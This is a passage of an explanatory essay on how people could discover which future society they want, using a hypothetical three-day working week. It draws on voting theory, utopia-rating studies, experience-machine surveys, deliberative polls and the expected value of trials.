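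Sydney Levine and colleagues avoid the last problem because their version takes into account how many people want to do the thing. Few people want to be nurses, so Mara's neighbour can become one with a clear conscience. But to use this version, Mara has to know how many others want what she wants.

The question can also mislead people who are choosing between sets of rules. Suppose one of the students had asked what would happen if everyone cooperated. She would have compared 9 points without the tax to 8 with it. If she had asked about everyone defecting, she would have compared 5 to 1. Either way, she would have chosen the game without the tax, which was the worse one. To choose correctly, she had to ask what everyone *would* do under each set of rules. Mara can imagine everyone working three days, but she also has to ask what they would do with their evenings, savings and ambitions once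 the law had changed.

### Three people and three working weeks

Suppose people could predict all of this. A society might still have no single ranking of the possible results. Mara, her brother and her mother rank three working weeks like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mara | Three days | Four days | Five days |
| Her brother | Four days | Five days | Three days |
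| Her mother | Five days | Three days | Four days |

Her mother prefers the current five-day week and ranks four days last, because she thinks it would disrupt the hospitals without giving anyone enough time to change their lives. Each person's ranking is consistent, but if the family votes on two options at a time, the results form a cycle: three days beats four (Mara and her mother), four beats five (Mara and her brother), and five beats three (her brother and her mother).

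The order of the votes then decides the result. If they first choose between three days and four, three wins but then loses to five. If they start with four and five, they end up with three days, and if they start with five and three, they end up with four. Even if all three knew their own and each other's preferences perfectly, they would still need to know who was setting the agenda to predict the result.

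In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other voting methods can't fully avoid this kind of problem. Suppose there are at least three options, and we want a method that turns any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for the group. We also want the group to prefer A to B whenever everyone does, and its ranking of A and B to depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that the only methods that do all this make one person a dictator, whose preferences always win.

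But majority preferences don't always form a cycle. If Mara's mother came to prefer four days to three because four is closer to five, she would rank three last, and the four-day week would beat both of the others. In general, if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those nearer her own favourite, the favourite of the person in the middle beats everything else. This may often be true of the number of working days, but it is less likely when a vote also covers pay, school hours and who works at night.

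### Would people agree in the end?

If everyone came to rank possible worlds the same way after enough thought, a society would have a single ranking after all. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which follows *No Easy Eutopia*, examines how likely this is.

There are reasons to hope that people's views will converge. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and control over one's own life are good. Many of their disagreements are about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better information, perhaps from very capable AI advisers, could settle the matter. Over the last few centuries, many societies have also turned against slavery and towards democracy, and most undemocratic governments now claim to be democratic.

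Forethought doubts that this agreement would last. People with different ultimate aims can all want health because it is useful for almost any purpose. But those aims, such as pleasure and friendship, may diverge once people can redesign human life completely. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more.

Some of the present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Movement towards modern values is also weak evidence of progress, because the people judging it hold those values.

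The essay's main argument is a dilemma. If there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may be very strange, and people might refuse to act on them or prefer not to learn them. If there are no such truths, there is no obvious reason for people with different starting points to reach the same conclusions. Even two people who wanted as much happiness as possible would still have to agree on which experiences were best and what kinds of mind could have them.

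How worrying this is depends on how much agreement people need. Forethought asks about futures close to the best possible and assumes that only a narrow range of futures qualifies, so small differences matter a great deal. Voters need much less agreement to rule out a disaster. Like Mara's two ideal advisors, they may agree on what to avoid and still disagree about the best working week.

People who agree about what is good also won't necessarily pursue it. They might become more generous once they had everything they wanted for themselves, but some wants have no limit, such as wanting more than a rival has. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

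### Making deals instead

People who never agree can still bargain, and Forethought considers this a more promising route. In one example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops dropping litter, and both think the world has improved. On a larger scale, most people might want a comfortable, free society, while a few want to create as much happiness as they can. If the majority took our galaxy and the minority took the other galaxies within reach, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. People can sometimes also share the same resources. For example, those who value bliss and those who value wisdom could create a society whose members had both.

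People with similar preferences don't always make the best trading partners. Two believers who each want to fill the world with temples to a different god have little to offer each other. Either could more easily strike a bargain with someone who mainly wants to protect forests.

Bargaining can also go badly wrong. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless Bob, who does care, pays. If a few people hold all the power, they don't need to bargain with the rest. A majority might ban something that matters little to them but a great deal to a minority. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments for agreement and compromise raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and he lowered it to between 5% and 10% after studying them more closely.

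Mara's family could look for a deal as well. The simplest would let everyone choose their own hours. Mara would work three days, her brother four and her mother five. But Mara wanted the three-day week *for everyone*. Under this deal, her friends might be at work on her free days, and Tom could still win the promotion by working longer than she does. Before accepting, she would want to know how many people would choose three days, and how many of them would go back to five once they saw how many days their colleagues worked.

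## Describing and trying out a world before committing to it

Mara can't know how many people would go back to five days until some of them have tried three. Before asking anyone to try it, she could write a detailed description of a three-day society and see whether her readers would want to live there. Writers have described ideal societies for centuries, but readers often find these places dreary or frightening.

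### Good parts, unappealing wholes

*Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, a 2021 essay by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports a rare attempt to measure how people react to descriptions of utopias. Karnofsky collected some descriptions, wrote others himself and had several hundred people rate them on a five-point scale. None averaged as high as 4. In a second essay, *Visualizing Utopia*, he reports that single features scored much higher. "No one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and the absence of racial and sexual discrimination all scored at least 4.5.

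Part of this gap may be arithmetic. If a utopia has ten features and each puts off a different, random 10% of readers, only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) will dislike none of them. The best-rated utopia let people do whatever they liked as long as they didn't interfere with anyone else, which leaves readers less to object to.

Karnofsky thinks utopias tend to sound dull, because they lack conflict, and uniform, because it is hard to describe many ways of living at once. He thinks they also tend to sound alien, and his example is *Walden Two*, a novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner about a community whose members work four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on things like music, chess and tennis. In a summary of the book, each sentence sounds to him like an improvement on life today, yet he pictures fake smiles and half-hearted tennis. Then he reads that personal thanks are taboo and that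 counsellors supervise behaviour, which reminds him of the dystopia *Brave New World*.

### Three explanations

An imagined world may seem to lack something because its description leaves out most of daily life. Karnofsky points out that people value many things about their lives that they can't easily name. He suspects that a description of today's world would have horrified most people a thousand years ago, though today's world is probably much better than theirs. Missing detail may not be the only problem, since *Walden Two* sounded worse to him as he learned more about it. But the details he learned were about its strange customs, not the ordinary pleasures that readers might miss.

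George Orwell offered a second explanation in the weekly Tribune, writing as John Freeman (1943). He thought people could describe happiness only by contrast. The Cratchits in *A Christmas Carol* are convincingly happy because for once they have enough to eat, and overworked people imagined heaven as endless rest. Orwell compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks happiness means not having toothache. In his view, they took something that was valuable because it was temporary and made it last for ever.

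This applies better to a feast than to health. Nobody wants cancer back so that they can enjoy being well, and the permanent absence of hunger was among the features people rated most highly. Orwell was also writing about what people can describe or imagine. Someone who has never been thirsty may take no delight in water and still be much better off for having it. So a world without contrast may sound flat even if life there would be good.

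The philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote in his *Autobiography* that in 1826, when he was 20, he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he worked for came about at once. He realised that he wouldn't, and fell into a long depression. He later wondered whether the pleasures of life would stop being pleasures once everyone was free and comfortable and nobody had to struggle. Wordsworth's poems helped him, because he found in them pleasures that everyone could share and that didn't depend on struggle.

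Mill also wrote that he was in a dull mood when he asked the question, so his answer may have been partly a forecasting error like the one Mara risks on a Friday evening. But he came to think that his upbringing and his plans for society had both neglected feeling and imagination. If he was right, he had noticed from his reaction that something was missing from the list of what he wanted.

A third explanation is that the gaps readers notice are often real. Orwell describes the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels*, as free from quarrels and insecurity but also from passion, including physical love. A reader who finds them dreary may be responding to the lack of passion. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world where technology can do everything better than people can. Someone who exercises for her health could take a pill instead, and a parent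 could leave much of the work of raising a child to a machine. A reader who wants others to need her has good reason to hesitate. Bostrom thinks people could replace some of this purpose by setting themselves artificial goals, as they do in games, or by keeping up traditions that a machine couldn't keep up for them.

We can test the third explanation by adding what was missing to the description and asking people again. Karnofsky describes a world where everyone has health, comfort and physical safety, but people still compete to make popular art and games, and feel jealous and disappointed. He expects most readers to find it better than the present but well short of ideal, though he doesn't report any ratings.

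All three explanations are probably right about some utopias, so Mara should ask her readers what put them off. If her brother says he would miss lunch with his colleagues, he has found something the law might take away. If he can only say her society sounds flat, the fault may be in her description. Yudkowsky thinks it is worth trying to describe a good future even if the attempt goes badly, because someone who never tries may not notice how little she is asking for.

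There is also a fourth possibility, which is that people dislike leaving the life they have. Philosophers have studied this with an imaginary machine.

### A life in a tank

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. If all that matters is how life feels from the inside, they should plug in. Nozick expected people to refuse, and in *The Experience Machine* he explained that they want to *do* certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

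Most people do refuse. But in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the question. He asked students to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation, and whether they wanted to leave it. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he told some students nothing about their real lives. He told others that they were really in a maximum-security prison, or that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

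The table gives his results along with those of later studies.

| The choice | People asked | Chose the machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plug in for the first time (Nozick's version) | 79 | 16% |
| Already plugged in, real life not described | 24 | 46% |
| Already plugged in, real life in prison | 24 | 87% |
| Already plugged in, real life in Monaco | 24 | 50% |
| A stranger who has spent half his life in the machine, which is more enjoyable | 82 | 55% |
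| The same stranger, but both lives equally enjoyable | 81 | 10% |

De Brigard concluded that people prefer whatever life they are used to, whether or not it is real. He still held this view in 2025, when he added in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that people may also be avoiding risk.

His groups were so small that the difference between 46% and 50% is a single student. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that only 13% chose reality when they were already plugged in, but that was in the prison version, where reality had little to offer. When students knew nothing about their real lives, slightly more than half chose to leave. If people cared only about keeping the life they had, nearly all would have stayed.

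The studies of the stranger, called Boris, try to remove the influence of people's attachment to their current lives. *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), by the philosopher Dan Weijers, presents a version of the story designed to be relatively free from bias. Boris has unknowingly moved between the machine and reality all his life, so neither is more familiar to him, and the respondents' own lives are not at stake. A small majority of respondents recommended the machine.

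People's attachment to the life they have explains only part of the change from 16% to 55%. *There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) attributes about 16 percentage points to a clearer story with fewer distractions, 12 to choosing for a stranger, and 12 to making the two lives equally familiar.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, raises a different objection. Nearly all of Boris's best experiences had happened in the machine, so someone could value reality and still recommend the machine to him because it would give him much more pleasure. When Rowland made the two lives equally enjoyable, 73 of 81 people chose reality. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

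According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this study is badly flawed because people couldn't answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference. If many others had thought so, they would probably have split about evenly between the two boxes. A more serious limitation is that Boris gave up nothing by living in reality, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that reality matters should choose it for him. The study therefore suggests that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much.

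### What people would leave behind

The philosopher Basil Smith had argued, against De Brigard, that staying in a familiar life isn't necessarily irrational. A student who leaves the simulation for Monaco loses everyone she knows. Weijers tested how much this matters. He asked 140 Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine offering a more enjoyable life, and 42% said yes. He told another 101 people that all their friends and relatives had already gone into machines of their own. They would never meet the real people again, but the machine would simulate them. Of these 101 people, 68% said they should accept.

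Relationships clearly influence the choice, though the second story may also have suggested that plugging in was normal. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, found that people who were interested in virtual reality, or had recently felt depressed, were more likely to accept. He tested many traits without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some of these links could be due to chance.

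People also find it hard to accept a story as written. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study had ignored part of the description, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. This is a mistake in a thought experiment, but if Mara's description promised well-staffed hospitals, a voter would have good reason to doubt that she could deliver them.

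A person's first reaction to a described world is some evidence of what she values, but it also reflects what she would have to give up to get there and whether she believes the description. Mara can separate these a little by reversing the question she puts to her brother. She could ask him to imagine that everyone had always worked three days a week and a politician proposed five days on higher pay. If he would oppose this as firmly as he now opposes three days, he probably dislikes the change more than the three-day week itself.

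In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a related check called the reversal test. They would ask someone who thinks a shorter working week would be worse whether a longer one would be better. If he says it would also be worse, he should explain why the present length is best. Mara's brother might have a good answer, such as that the country has trained only enough nurses for a five-day week. That is a reason to change slowly, but it doesn't show that a three-day week would be worse once the country had trained more.

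### Asking someone who is already there

Mara could ask people who already live in something like the world she wants, instead of reacting to a description of it. In 2009, Gilbert and colleagues tested how much such reports help. Young women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a particular man. Some saw his photograph and a profile he had written. Others saw only how much a woman they didn't know had enjoyed her date with him, and their errors were about half as large. Even so, most of the women thought the profile would be the better guide.

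A short date with the same man is an easy case because the two women had almost the same experience, but something similar may hold in much graver situations. *Self vs. Other in Affective Forecasting* cites a report that many healthy Americans said they didn't want to die in a hospital or nursing home, while 90% of dying patients, most of them in hospitals, preferred this to having their families care for them. The healthy people may not have foreseen how much care they would need or how they would feel about burdening their families. But the patients may also have come to prefer the place they were already in, as De Brigard's students seemed to.

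These reports are most useful to Mara on everyday questions. People who already work three days a week can tell her whether the fourth free day feels long, and their answer is probably better than her guess. But most of them chose those hours, and none has lived in a society where everyone works three days.

### Practice

Practice can also teach people what they want, as Plott suggested. In 1987, the economists Don Coursey, John Hovis and William Schulze held repeated auctions over who would taste a very bitter liquid. At first, people demanded far more money to taste it than others would pay to avoid it. As the auctions continued, the demands fell towards what people would pay. People seemed to be discovering how much they disliked the taste. But in 2003, Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that people's bids in repeated markets moved towards the prices they had just seen.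 Bids that settle may therefore reflect other people's bids as well as a person's own taste.

People also choose what to practise. Jason Delaney, Sarah Jacobson and Thorsten Moenig showed in a 2020 model that someone who has to learn her tastes by experience may never learn some of them, because trying one thing means giving up another. If Mara's brother wrongly expects to hate part-time work, he will never take a part-time job and find out that he is wrong. His preference for a five-day week will be steady but mistaken. In the model, this is more likely with things that are expensive, rare or available only in large amounts, and a new way of organising society is all three.

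### Talking it over

When people can't try something out, they can at least learn more before they decide. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll for this. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a few days to talk in moderated small groups and question experts. Then they survey the participants again.

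Electricity companies in Texas held eight of these polls in the late 1990s. On average, the share of customers willing to pay more each month for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. Customers may have learned what different kinds of power would cost and how each would affect the air. They might not have paid as much as they said they would. We also can't tell from the change whether they discovered a preference or formed one during the weekend.

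Discussion doesn't always improve people's views. In 2005, Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein had residents of Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and the more conservative Colorado Springs discuss subjects such as climate change in separate groups. Most groups in both cities became more extreme. Fishkin's random samples, moderators and balanced briefing papers should reduce this danger, because people hear from those who disagree with them.

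If Mara took part in such a poll on the working week, a hospital manager could tell her how long it takes to train a nurse, and a night-shift worker could point out what she had overlooked. She would better understand what she was voting for, but she still wouldn't know how she would feel after forty weeks of free Thursdays.

### Experiments in living

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that people should be free to try different ways of life, as long as they don't harm others, because only practice can show what each is worth. He called these "experiments of living". His argument doesn't require anyone to describe the ideal society first. A few people try something, and others copy it or avoid it after seeing how it turns out.

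Karnofsky also prefers changing the world step by step to designing a utopia in advance. He writes that many features of modern life would horrify someone from 300 years ago, but that a person who had lived through the whole period one step at a time might feel fine about them. This is a reason to distrust horror at a distant world, but a weaker reason to trust the steps, since each one may also change the person who judges the next.

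He imagines an extreme version, in which people start in a waiting room with four doors. One leads to the present world without things like disease and hunger, one to constant pleasure, and the other two to worlds in between. Everyone chooses a door and a rule for reconsidering. For example, someone might choose to remember the waiting room and be free to return at any time. Or she might forget it but find herself back there after ten years, able to choose again.

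Coming back helps only if she can still judge well when she does. After ten years of constant pleasure, her wish to stay might be an adaptive preference.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose staying at five days is worth 0 to Mara. She thinks there is a 60% chance that the three-day week will be worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it will be worth −10. If she has to commit now, its expected value is

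0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

so she should vote for it. Now suppose a trial would show for certain which it is, at a cost of 1. If the result is good, the country adopts the three-day week. If it is bad, everyone goes back to five days. The expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

The trial is worth more because it lets her avoid the bad outcome. It would raise the expected value from 2 to 6 if she gave up nothing for it, so she should be willing to give up as much as 4.

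Real trials sometimes give the wrong answer. If r is the chance that the trial is right, whether the three-day week is really good or bad for her, then following its result is worth

0.6 × r × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − r) × 10 − 1 = 10r − 5

A trial that is right 80% of the time is worth 3, still better than committing now. At 70% it is worth 2, the same as committing now, and below that Mara would do better to skip it. The calculation also assumes that everyone can go back without losing anything.

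### How trials mislead

In 2025, Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues reported on trials of a four-day week in which nearly 2,900 employees at 141 organisations in six countries worked shorter hours for six months on the same pay. Their burnout fell, and their job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved, compared with employees at 12 companies that kept their usual hours.

This is encouraging for Mara, and better evidence than any description she could write. But the organisations had volunteered, so they may have been the ones where shorter hours were easiest to arrange. The employees also had a strong reason to make the trial work, because they might keep the extra day off if it did. They might not work as hard to protect a day off that the law guaranteed.

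Trials like this are too small to show the equilibrium effects of changing a whole society. For example, a company in the trial can hire extra staff from firms that still work five days. Suppose half of Mara's 40% risk is that she would be bored, which a small trial would reveal, and half is that the hospitals would fail, which it wouldn't. The trial then looks good in 80% of cases, but in a quarter of these the hospitals fail later. Following its result is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 3. The trial is still worth having, but someone who takes a good result as proof will expect +10 when the real average is 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5.

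Most trials are also temporary, and people behave differently when they know that something will end. Few people would change career or move house for a six-month trial. The American government had a similar problem when it tested guaranteed incomes in the 1970s. Most families knew that the payments would stop after a few years, so they had a reason to take time off while the payments covered some of their lost wages, but also a reason to keep a job they would need later. Either reason could make the trial a poor guide to how people would behave under a permanent policy.

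A trial can also change the people who take part. If Mara works three days a week for a year and then says it is worth +10, she may have learned how much she values it, or she may have adapted her preferences to it, in Elster's sense. She could write down beforehand what she hopes for and what would make her return to her old schedule, then compare this with what she says at the end. If the two differ, she will at least know she has to decide which to trust.

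Mara could make the trial more informative by running it across a whole region, including hospitals, for ten years. That would show what happens when most people have the same days off and employers can't easily hire from elsewhere. But by the end, some nurses would have left the profession, children would have grown up with the new hours, and Mara would be judging the result with values shaped by those ten years. Going back to five days would then be another large change.
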